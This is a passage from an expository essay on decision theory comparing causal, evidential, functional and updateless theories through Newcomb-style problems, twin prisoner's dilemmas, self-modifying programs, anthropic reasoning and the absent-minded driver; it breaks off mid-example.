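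Schwarz is more troubled by a companion case in which the agent bets on the laws themselves. Elga (2021) proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that a causal decision theorist can't easily get both cases right. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, and suppose the agent thinks D more likely than not. In the first case, she raises her hand to affirm D or keeps it down to deny D, and she cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should raise it.

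In the second case, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand. She badly wants H to be true but slightly prefers to keep her hand down. She can't affect the state of the world in 1900, so anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should say that she ought to keep it down.

Write R for the supposition that she raises her hand and N for the supposition that she does not. The first verdict requires that P_R(D) be greater than P_N(not D). The second requires that P_N(H) be at least P_R(H), since her preference for keeping her hand down may be as slight as we like. Two further facts follow from the definition of H. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. If she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false. Putting these together,

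P_N(not D) ≥ P_N(H) ≥ P_R(H) ≥ P_R(D) > P_N(not D)

which is impossible, because no number is greater than itself.

The proof applies to any theory that values an act by its expected results on the supposition that the agent performs it. EDT is one such theory, and it rejects the second verdict. Causal decision theorists want to keep both verdicts. Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* explains that this is because an agent has no more control over the laws than over what her twin did yesterday, so she should hold the laws and her twin's act fixed. But the past and the laws together determine her own act, which she can't hold fixed while she considers doing something else.

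Several philosophers have tried to repair CDT. Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) defends a theory on which, had the agent chosen differently, the laws would have held and the initial conditions would have been the same. To keep both claims, Gallow has to reject the principle that whatever follows from two things that would have been true would also have been true. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* lets the meaning of "would" vary with the context of the decision. Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) excludes combinations of act and circumstance that the laws of nature rule out. This repair accepts a limited version of Carlsmith's premise that some outcomes are not available, but it preserves dominance reasoning in many other cases.

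In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) instead questions whether the agent should use the same probabilities in both of Elga's cases. She treats the laws as a very accurate predictor. An agent who learns what is at stake may become more confident that she will perform a certain act, and therefore that the predictor foresaw it. The agent's probabilities may then change differently in the two cases.

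In Fusco's example, an agent in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. She starts out 75% confident that she will stay. In one problem, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it foresaw that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it foresaw that she would go. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. She leans towards staying, which makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken. In the other problem, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it foresaw that she would stay, and there is $5 for her in Secaucus if she goes. Going gets her $5 more whether or not the $20 is in her account, so she takes the bus and grows more confident that the predictor foresaw it. She begins both problems with the same probabilities but chooses different acts and ends with different probabilities.

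If she faced both offers at once, their payoffs would be added together, creating a new problem in which neither act dominates. At her initial probabilities, going would be worth $23.75 and staying $22.50, so CDT would at first favour the bus without contradicting itself.

Fusco's reply works against a proof that compares two problems, but Elga has another argument that uses only one. Suppose the agent holds both H and D fixed, and let h be her probability for H. If she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true, so the probability of D is at most h. If she keeps it down, D can be true only if H is false, so the probability of D is at most 1 − h. At least one of these limits is a half or less, but she was supposed to think D more likely than that. Changing her probabilities during deliberation doesn't remove this problem. She has to let either the past or the laws vary with whether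 she raises her hand, unless she may suppose impossible combinations.

### A buyer who expects to lose

People seldom bet on the state of the world in 1900, so a causal decision theorist might accept odd results there. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a more ordinary transaction. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he cannot randomise in a way she can't predict.

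Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and let p₀ be his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. These add up to 1. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. The two figures add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. A causal decision theorist holds the contents fixed and values that box at

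0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more, so he buys a box. But whichever one he buys, the seller has probably foreseen it, and the chance that it contains money is only 0.25. His expected result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

The buyer knows all this beforehand. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he bought is probably empty. An evidential decision theorist wouldn't buy a box, so they would lose nothing.

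The example can also produce a guaranteed loss. Suppose that on Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit to refusing the boxes, and he expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by turning down both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an evidential decision theorist would also pay on Monday if she knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the fault lies with Tuesday's choice.

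One causalist answer is that the buyer should be harder to predict. By tossing a coin the seller could not predict, he would find the money half the time and gain $0.50 on average. But standard CDT never prefers the coin to the box that looks better, and it permits tossing only when the boxes look equally good. A seller who could see him toss it might also empty both boxes. The seller could also profit with accuracy well below 75%. If she were right 55% of the time and put $2.10 in the box she expected him to leave, one box would still look worth at least 5 cents more than its price, and he would lose 5.5 cents on average. Most people are at least this predictable in some settings. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

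A bolder answer is to defend the purchase. If someone refuses to buy, the seller probably predicted it, so both boxes probably contain $3, and she has declined to pay $1 for either. On this view, she makes the same mistake as the one-boxer who leaves a thousand dollars behind, and the buyer loses money because the seller outguessed him. The answer is consistent, but it is harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem, because the buyer could have kept his dollar by doing nothing, while a two-boxer can say that the predictor never gave him a chance at the million.

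## Choosing as if for all compared with causing all to act

An agent who cooperates with her twin in a prisoner's dilemma makes the same calculation as someone who can cause both players' choices. This is true whether or not she controls her twin in any sense, so we don't need to settle the dispute about control before asking what each kind of chooser can do that the other can't.

### Three choosers in the same dilemma

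Three agents each face the twin prisoner's dilemma. The first chooses her own act and treats the probability that her twin cooperates as fixed. The second has a switch that makes both players cooperate or both defect. The third has no switch, but she chooses her own act as if it determined what both players do.

| Chooser | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the twin's act fixed | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
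| Presses a switch that sets both acts | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Chooses as if setting both acts | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent with the switch makes both players cooperate, because her act now causes her twin's. If someone cuts the wire, she goes back to defecting, even if she is certain that her twin will still match her. The agent who chooses as if for both players cooperates with or without the wire. A causal decision theorist therefore accepts the figures in the last row but objects to using them when nothing the agent does makes the twin act.

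*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* separates three things an agent might mean by "what if I cooperate?": what she should expect if she learns that she cooperates, what would change if something caused her to cooperate, and what else would be different if her decision procedure returned "cooperate". The three questions have the same answer when the wire is in place. Without it, the answer to the causal question differs from the other two, even though all three assume the same physical effects for each act.

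MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe the difference as two ways of altering a program. The twins have the same source code, and a compiler in each room turns it into a working policy. An engineer with access to the agent's machine could alter the compiled policy there, which would leave her twin's policy unchanged. One can also imagine the source code compiling differently everywhere, which would change both policies. No engineer could bring this about, because what a given piece of code compiles to is a matter of logic.

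The two changes also differ in how anyone could learn their effects. An agent can test a switch by pressing it, but she needs an argument to justify choosing as if for both twins. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, an agent could in principle learn what her acts cause from a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns acts to agents like her and records the results. If an outsider assigned one twin's act, the other twin's act would not change. That is the right result for a causal decision theorist, but it doesn't tell an FDT agent what she wants to know, because an assigned act is no longer the output of the shared algorithm.

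### Where the switch and the as-if choice come apart

The switch and the as-if choice are worth the same only because the other player is a twin. If the other player were a stranger who always defects, the switch would still make him cooperate, and the agent would still get a million dollars. Without the switch, she would get nothing by cooperating and $1,000 by defecting. Under FDT she should defect, because the stranger's act does not depend on her algorithm. Choosing as if for all instances is therefore not a general policy of cooperating in the hope that others will follow.

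Suppose the agent wrongly believes the stranger is her twin. With a switch, her mistake costs her nothing, because the outcome depends only on the wiring. Without one, she cooperates, he defects, and she leaves with nothing while he collects $1,001,000. The as-if choice depends entirely on an assumption about how the other player reasons, which a real switch does not require.

In other cases the as-if choice covers acts that a switch can't set. If the twin chose yesterday, a switch pressed today can set only the agent's own act, and setting it to "defect" gains her $1,000. An agent who chooses as if for both still cooperates, as long as knowing the order doesn't change the algorithm's output. Distance doesn't matter to her either. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, places the copies so far apart that a signal at the speed of light would arrive too late, which rules out any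 switch.

A switch with a separate lever for each room would let the agent defect while her twin cooperates, and earn $1,001,000. Choosing as if for both players cannot achieve this, because any reason she finds for exploiting her twin is also a reason for her twin to exploit her. She can reach only the outcomes in which both act alike, so she has much less power than someone who could actually direct the other player.

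Deciding as one of the copies also differs from interfering with one from outside. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, notes that a programmer who can alter one copy after the copying should make it defect. The programmer's decision is not an instance of the copies' algorithm, so it doesn't change the other copy, and an FDT agent in the programmer's position would also make that one copy defect. But if a copy considers making this change to itself, so does the other copy.

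### Committing before the copies exist

A causal decision theorist can still get both copies to cooperate if she acts early enough. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a program that follows CDT and can rewrite its own code. There are four stages:

1. The program may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy may rewrite itself.
4. The copies play the prisoner's dilemma against each other.

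At the first stage, the program can cause both players to cooperate by rewriting itself to cooperate, since both will be copies of the new code. With the payoffs used here, that yields $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, so the program would pay almost $999,000 for the chance to make this change. At the third stage, the same change would affect only the copy that makes it. That copy would lose $1,000 whatever the other does, so neither makes the change.

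The program has the same goal and the same information about the game at both stages, but it reaches opposite conclusions because it can no longer causally influence one of the players after the copying. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as a defect in the theory, because the program aims for one outcome before the copying and another afterwards, and beforehand it would pay to prevent the change.

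An advance commitment causally binds later instances, whether or not they would agree with it, because the agent makes it before they exist. A causal decision theorist can therefore approve of it without believing in acausal influence. But the agent has to foresee the problem and have some way of binding herself, which may take considerable resources. Carlsmith stresses that his own case for cooperating is not an argument for committing in advance, because an agent could follow it just as well after being copied as before.

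Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use, and that CDT fails this test if it advises agents to stop following it at the first opportunity. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency and still regard CDT as rational. An example from Carlsmith gives their position some support. If a powerful being paid millions to anyone who believed that Paris was in Ohio, acquiring the belief might be worthwhile, but it would still be false. Similarly, that an agent would benefit from becoming a cooperator doesn't prove that cooperating is the right choice.

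The comparison has a weakness, though, because the believer in Ohio is rewarded for a mistake about geography, whatever she goes on to do, while the cooperating copies are rewarded only for how they act.

### What a rewritten CDT agent still ignores

A CDT agent with full power over its own code would not turn itself into an FDT agent, so self-modification does not end the dispute between the two theories. Suppose a predictor examines the agent at 7 a.m. and immediately either fills box B or leaves it empty. The agent can rewrite itself at 8 a.m. and faces the boxes at 9 a.m. The contents are settled by 8 a.m., so the agent reasons as any two-boxer does and gives itself code that takes both boxes. If the predictor instead examined it at 8.30 a.m., the new code would cause the prediction, and the agent would give itself code that takes one box.

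Writers call the resulting program "Son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, it acts as if it controls only those linked events causally downstream of its own creation. The new program takes one box if Newcomb's predictor examined it directly. If the predictor instead examined the original program and worked out what successor that program would write, the new program takes both boxes, however accurate the prediction. Any further programs it writes use the same moment as the cutoff. The predictor may be equally reliable before and after that moment, so the cutoff looks arbitrary to anyone who does not already accept CDT.

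Soares and Fallenstein use blackmail to show that the division could be costly. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy program that trades on the stock market. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. The program knows all this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

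If a program would rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher can work this out from the original code and won't release the virus. A CDT program doesn't make the change, because it treats the researcher's model of its original code as separate from itself, with behavior that is already fixed. If the model predicts a refusal, there will be no virus, so the change is unnecessary. If the model predicts payment, the virus will come anyway, and refusing will cost $150 million instead of $100 million. The program might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change, if it is certain that its simulated counterpart would avoid it too. It also won't rewrite itself before the researcher obtains the code, because the researcher will reason from the original version.

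Vladimir Nesov, replying to Carlsmith's essay, describes the process as a gradual loss of concern, in which a CDT agent stops taking account of events as they drop out of its causal future. The agent can prevent further losses by rewriting itself, but this does not restore the concern it has already lost.

Whether this matters in practice depends on who could have modelled the agent earlier. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that humans face almost no such problem, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail. That seems right about predictors, but it is less reassuring for a program whose original code others may have kept. The argument also leaves out people who reason alike. If two strangers already share a way of deciding, neither can bind the other by making a commitment now, so they never had a causal route to cooperation.

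### Choosing a policy from before one's observations

Updateless decision theory (UDT) gives the benefits of an advance commitment to agents who never made one. A UDT agent considers every policy she might follow, judges each by the probabilities she had before observing anything, and then takes the action that the best policy prescribes for what she has observed. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, she pays the driver.

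The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the million depends on how the agent would respond to a full box B, illustrates the method. The agent may see box B full or empty, and in either case she can take one box or both, so she has four policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the policies have the following expected values.

| If B is full | If B is empty | Calculation | Expected value |
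|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 if B is full and take it if B is empty. A UDT agent who sees the million therefore leaves the $1,000, although she knows that taking it would make her total $1,001,000. CDT and EDT agents, who take both boxes whatever they see, follow the policy worth $11,000. Before the prediction, either would pay up to $979,010 to bind themselves to the best policy.

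Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If she can't see into box B, leaving the $1,000 is still evidence that B contains the million, so she leaves it and probably gets the million. They find it alarming that an agent should expect to lose money by learning a relevant fact when she could ignore it. A UDT agent never needs the blindfold, because she has already decided how to respond to whatever she sees.

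The wording of the problem matters because a predictor that had to forecast simply whether the agent would take one box could not always be accurate. An agent who takes only box B when it is empty, and both boxes when it is full, would make every such forecast wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this contradiction by making the prediction depend on the agent's rule for responding to what she sees, rather than on the act itself. In the version above, the predictor forecasts only her response to a full box, which she can't falsify by responding differently to an empty one.

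Policy choice needs some care, because "do what you would have committed to do" can be bad advice. In an example from Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. If she filled in a form last year, she gets $100 off. The best plan was to fill in the form and then join, but she can't remember whether she did. If p is her probability that she did, joining is worth

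p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

so she should join only if p is at least a half. An agent who acted as though she had carried out the best plan would join even if she had almost certainly forgotten the form. The discount depends on a piece of paper, while the predictor's million depends on how she would respond to a full box. Barnett argues that a properly stated policy theory can respect this difference and give the same answer as CDT about the gym.

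UDT chooses policies and assumes that one output determines what every instance of an algorithm does. MacDermott and colleagues show that a theory can do either without the other.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, B full | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| CDT, choosing policies | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT, updating on observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
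| FDT, choosing policies | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The policy version of CDT takes one box because, in their graphs, the predictor responds to the agent's policy, so a different policy would cause a different prediction. It still defects against a twin, because the agent's policy doesn't cause her twin's. Soares and Fallenstein find the same limit in their blackmail case, where a version of CDT that chooses policies still pays the researcher who has its original code. Choosing a policy is like having made a commitment, in that it influences only what it causes. To cooperate with a twin, an agent must also choose as if for every instance of her algorithm.

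### Whether acts and policies answer different questions

Some philosophers think that UDT and CDT need not compete. In his critique of FDT, William MacAskill describes a "global" version of CDT that evaluates characters as well as acts. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. *You're Not One "You"* similarly presents supporters of the rival theories as talking past each other.

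*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* goes further and gives the two subjects different names. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how an agent should bind her future self to act irrationally. An agent who makes one general commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, then acts as FDT recommends. When the hitchhiker pays, she can admit that paying is irrational and say that she is honoring her past self's commitment. The essay doesn't ultimately endorse this account, but says it makes FDT's recommendations easier to accept.

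In *Coherent Care* (2026), Abram Demski argues against the truce because he thinks it relies on too narrow an idea of a decision problem. Philosophers usually describe a problem by what an agent believes at one moment and which acts are open to her. Demski calls this a decision-point. At a decision-point where box B is visibly full, the only question left is whether to take another $1,000, so anyone who recommends leaving it must be answering a different question.

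Demski prefers to define a decision problem as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. In the transparent Newcomb problem, one first determines what the procedure would do on seeing a full box and fills or empties the box accordingly. Then one shows it the result, lets it choose, and counts the money. CDT and UDT both provide procedures that specify what to do on seeing a full box, so they apply to the same problem and one can compare their average winnings. With the 99% predictor, CDT averages $11,000 and UDT averages $990,010.

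Demski changed the definition because some problems have a defect that can't be seen from the decision-point alone. In the smoking lesion, an agent who follows CDT and knows it expects to smoke whether or not she has the lesion, so the correlation between smoking and cancer can't hold among agents like her. Her beliefs at the decision-point may be consistent, but nobody could put her in that situation without misinforming her. He thinks it is unfair to judge a theory by what it recommends to a misinformed agent.

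Demski therefore asks that problems be "observation calibrated", meaning that whenever an agent can actually make an observation, the probabilities she acts on match the true probabilities given that observation. The transparent Newcomb problem passes this test for any decision procedure, but the smoking lesion problem fails it for CDT. A stricter test would require the agent the predictor imagines to know that she may be imaginary, which favors theories in which agents update on their observations. Demski prefers the looser test because it seems to cover more problems, though he allows that the two may be equally general.

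David Lewis had already resisted requirements of this kind. In a passage that Demski quotes, Lewis asks why decision theory should not also be used to advise agents who are only partly rational and lack self-knowledge. Demski answers that this makes sense for someone giving advice but not for someone designing an agent, since nobody builds in flaws on purpose.

Demski's definition puts the theories in competition, but it won't persuade a committed two-boxer that UDT wins. She can agree that UDT's procedure earns more on average and reply, as Lewis did about rich one-boxers, that its followers are offered boxes with more money in them and then needlessly leave $1,000 behind. Scoring whole procedures assumes that a choice is rational if it comes from the most profitable procedure, and she denies that.

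Demski's other argument is harder to dismiss, because it appeals to the agent's own purposes. He regards an agent as a collection of decisions that serve common ends, much as an animal's heart and teeth do, so good advice shouldn't make those decisions work against one another. Under the truce, the agent is advised in the morning to pay as much as $979,010 to stop herself from taking $1,000 in the afternoon, and in the afternoon she is advised to take it. Saying that the two pieces of advice answer different questions doesn't help her, because she has to act on both.

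A defender of the truce may answer that the later self knows more. Demski leaves some room for this answer in discussing counterfactual mugging. In this case, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. Under UDT, she should pay if the coin was fair, because the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss. Demski allows that she may refuse without being inconsistent if she cares only about what happens in the actual world, because when she learns how the coin landed, she also learns which outcomes she cares about. He says he has not fully worked out this idea.

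He also concedes that UDT has a real drawback, which is that the agent needs a prior, the set of probabilities from which she judges her policies, and the decision problem doesn't supply one. Suppose the coin had only one chance in a thousand of landing heads. The policy of paying would then have been worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90, and a UDT agent should refuse. But if all she now believes about the coin is that it landed tails, her situation is the same as in the original case, and she can't work out from it which policy was best. CDT and EDT agents refuse in both cases, and they need only their present beliefs (and, for CDT, some causal information) to decide.

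Textbook problems specify the agent's prior, but outside them it is unclear how much the agent should pretend not to know, including which mathematical truths. A bad prior would also do lasting damage, because a UDT agent keeps using it to rank policies no matter how much she later observes. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* acknowledges that in some senses UDT does not learn, and describes attempts to let an agent revise some of her probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. Demski suggests keeping the prior alongside the agent's present beliefs, which would let her distinguish the two coins but would not settle which prior she should start from.

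## Reaching the same choice by doubting which instance one is

An updateless agent takes one box because she judges policies by the probabilities she had before the problem began. A causal decision theorist may make the same choice using only her present beliefs, if she is unsure which instance of her algorithm she is. A predictor who simulates her creates another chooser, who also seems to face two boxes. If she is the simulated one, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box B.

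Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), argues that a reliable predictor has to reproduce all the memories and thoughts of the person facing the boxes, because she could let any passing thought decide her choice. He counts anything that can reproduce them as another copy of her. She can't prove that she is the original by pinching herself, because the copy does the same. Aaronson thinks he can therefore take the million and still believe that the future doesn't affect the past.

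The predictor also needs the simulation to be unsure whether it is the real agent. Joe Carlsmith notes that if a sign on the wall identified it as a simulation, it could take one box, and the real agent, knowing she was real, could then take both boxes, contrary to the prediction, and find the million.

### What the doubt is worth

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) supposes that the predictor runs one very accurate simulation and that both choosers want the real agent to get as much money as possible. The table shows what the real agent receives.

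| The chooser is | Takes one box | Takes both boxes | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, and box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| Real, and box B is empty | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Simulated, and the real agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Simulated, and the real agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing dominates for the real agent and one-boxing dominates for the simulation, so neither act dominates for a chooser who doesn't know which she is. If she thinks the two equally likely, one-boxing is better by

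0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The calculation is causal because she holds the other chooser's act fixed. One-boxing is better as long as her probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

An FDT agent also takes one box, but for a different reason. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that under theories like FDT, the agent influences both her own act and the prediction. A causal decision theorist who is unsure which instance she is thinks she influences only one of the two, and she doesn't know which.

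### Giving each possible instance its weight

Her answer depends on her self-locating beliefs, which are the probabilities she assigns to being each instance or to being at each moment. With one real agent and one simulation, equal probabilities seem natural. The right probabilities are less obvious when the number of instances is uncertain.

Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who is right 75% of the time and starts by tossing a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor decides at random whether to fill box B. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. There is therefore one chooser after heads and two after tails, the agent and the simulation.

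Under the rule known as thirding, or the self-indication assumption, the agent weights every possible instance by how often she should expect it to occur. If N(s) is the expected number of times that situation s arises under her policy, her probability of being in s is

P(s) = N(s) / Σ N(s′)

where the sum runs over all the situations she might be in. Here there are three: real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails. Each has an expected number of one half, so each gets a probability of 1/3. The rival rule, halfing, leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 and divides the other half between the two choosers after tails, so the agent's probability of being simulated is 1/4. Both names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin decides whether experimenters wake someone once or twice.

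The agent takes one box under either rule, since one-boxing is better by about $332,667 with thirding and $249,250 with halfing. But the rules can lead to different choices when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability 0.0014 and otherwise guesses, so that it is right 50.07% of the time. Judged beforehand, a policy of one-boxing is worth $400 more than a policy of two-boxing. A causal decision theorist who uses thirding also finds one-boxing better, by about $399, but one who uses halfing finds it worse by about $299 and takes both boxes.

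Thirding agrees with the earlier judgement because each chooser counts only what her own act causes, and thirding weights the choosers so that these separate effects add up to the effect of the policy. With the 75% predictor, the expected number of choosers is 1.5, and each expects to gain $332,667 by one-boxing. Multiplying the two gives about $499,000, which is how much better the policy of one-boxing is beforehand. With one certain simulation, there are two choosers and each expects to gain $499,500, so the total is $999,000, again the difference between the two policies.

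### The absent-minded driver

Economists met the same problem in studying people who forget. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

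If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the trip is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, which makes the trip worth 4/3.

Now suppose that he sets out with this plan and comes to an exit. He was certain to reach the first exit and had a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so thirding gives him a probability of 3/5 that he is at the first and 2/5 that he is at the second. If he reconsiders his plan, assuming that whatever p he picks now will apply at both exits, he maximises

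3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4(1 − p) + p)

The best p is now 1/3. He has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed, but he now wants to abandon his plan. The only plan he would keep on this reasoning is to continue with probability 4/9, which makes the trip worth only about 1.19.

He has counted the second exit twice. It appears in the formula as a place where he may already be, and also as a place where he will carry out whatever he decides at the first exit. A causal reasoner avoids this by treating his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, then

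U(exit) = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

U(continue) = 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Exiting and continuing are worth the same, so he has no objection to continuing with probability 2/3, as he planned. This result depends on thirding. With halfing, he would give the first exit a probability of 2/3 and value exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he would want to continue for certain.

Piccione and Rubinstein offer this as one way out of what they call a paradox. They think both ways of reasoning at the exit have some appeal but neither is always valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there was no paradox to resolve. They agree that the driver must consider different things when planning and when acting, but find no inconsistency between the two.

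### Why a causal reasoner can endorse the best policy

Here, a causal reasoner endorses a policy if she can't do better by departing from it on this occasion, given that she expects to follow it on every other. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a causal reasoner who uses thirding can endorse all ex ante optimal policies, those with the highest expected utility before the problem begins. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves the corresponding result for agents who respond to what they currently observe and remember nothing earlier. (SIA stands for the self-indication assumption.) In both settings, the instances are exact copies that follow one policy and share one goal.

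The proof compares a policy with a slightly different one. Suppose the agent sometimes performs act a, and she moves a small amount of probability, ε, from a to another act b. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of performing a on one occasion of type s and following the original policy on all others. The change in the policy's value is approximately

ΔV ≈ ε × Σ N(s) × [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

The approximation ignores cases where the change affects her act on two or more occasions. Their probability is on the order of ε², which becomes negligible as ε shrinks.

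A causal reasoner at one of these occasions compares b with a by taking the same differences in Q and weighting them by her probabilities for where she is. With thirding, those probabilities are the numbers N(s) divided by their total, N. So

ΔV ≈ ε × N × [U(b) − U(a)]

Her policy is ex ante optimal, so she does not prefer b to any act that it sometimes prescribes. If she did, moving a little probability from that act to b would improve the policy.

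We can check this for the driver. The slope of V(p) is 4 − 6p, and his causal gain from continuing is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), where 1 + p is the expected number of exits he reaches. Both are zero at p = 2/3.

The theorem also applies to some of the problems that seemed to require updateless reasoning, if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor shows the simulation a full box B and fills the real one only if the simulation leaves the $1,000 behind. Suppose the agent's policy is to leave it. When she sees a full box, she may be either chooser, and leaving the $1,000 is better by

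0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000

If her policy were to take both boxes, only the simulation would see a full box. On seeing one, she would know that she was the simulation, and would again do better to leave the $1,000.

In counterfactual mugging, suppose that after heads the predictor simulates asking the agent for the $100, and gives the real agent $10,000 if the simulation pays. An agent who hears the request is then as likely to be simulated as real, so paying still has an expected value of $4,950, as it did before the toss. A causal reasoner therefore pays because she can't be sure the coin really landed tails, whereas a UDT agent pays even when she knows it did.

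### Worse policies that she can also endorse

The converse of the theorem is false, because a causal reasoner can endorse policies that are far from optimal. Suppose the first exit is now worth 1 to the driver, the second exit 0, and the end of the highway 2. He should continue at both exits. But if he expects to exit whenever he can, he concludes that he must be at the first exit. Exiting there gives him 1, while continuing would take him to the second exit, where he expects to turn off and get 0. So he exits, and he endorses the policy of always exiting.

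He could also endorse always continuing. Which policy he follows depends on what he already expects himself to do, and nothing in his reasoning favours the better one. He can even endorse the worst policy available, which is to continue with probability 1/4. The trip is then worth only 0.875, but at an exit he values both acts at 0.8, so he sees no reason to change. Taylor compares this to players with a common goal who settle on a poor arrangement because none of them can improve it alone. An agent who compares whole policies avoids this problem.

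Newcomb's problem can set the same trap. Neal considers a predictor who runs three simulations and goes by the majority. All four choosers take one box with the same probability p and randomise independently. Then a chooser's gain from one-boxing is

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

because she is simulated with probability 3/4, and a simulation changes the prediction only if the other two disagree. The best p is about 0.99983, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal uses this to argue against treating the real and simulated choosers as one person who must act in one way, since they do best if their acts can differ.

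By the same formula, if p is 0, the gain from one-boxing is −$250. An agent who expects every instance to take both boxes also expects the two other simulations to outvote her, so she takes both boxes and the real agent gets $1,000. Simulation therefore gives a causal decision theorist a way to get the million, but with several simulations she gets it only if she starts out expecting her instances to one-box.

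An agent who can't randomise may have the opposite difficulty, with no policy he can endorse. In the original driver problem, exiting looks better if he expects always to continue (an expected payoff of 2 against 1), but continuing looks better if he expects always to exit (4 against 0). *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports that in games with this kind of forgetting, players who can randomise always have at least one policy they can endorse.

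### When the other process is not an exact copy

Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem assumes that every instance follows exactly the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal reasoner can still endorse the best policy when other processes depend on hers more loosely. They describe the link with a dependence function F, where an agent who cooperates with probability p expects the other process to cooperate with probability F(p). For an exact copy, F(p) = p.

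Their main example is an awkward prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea's twin Theodora makes her choice twice, and a drug stops her from remembering the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times.

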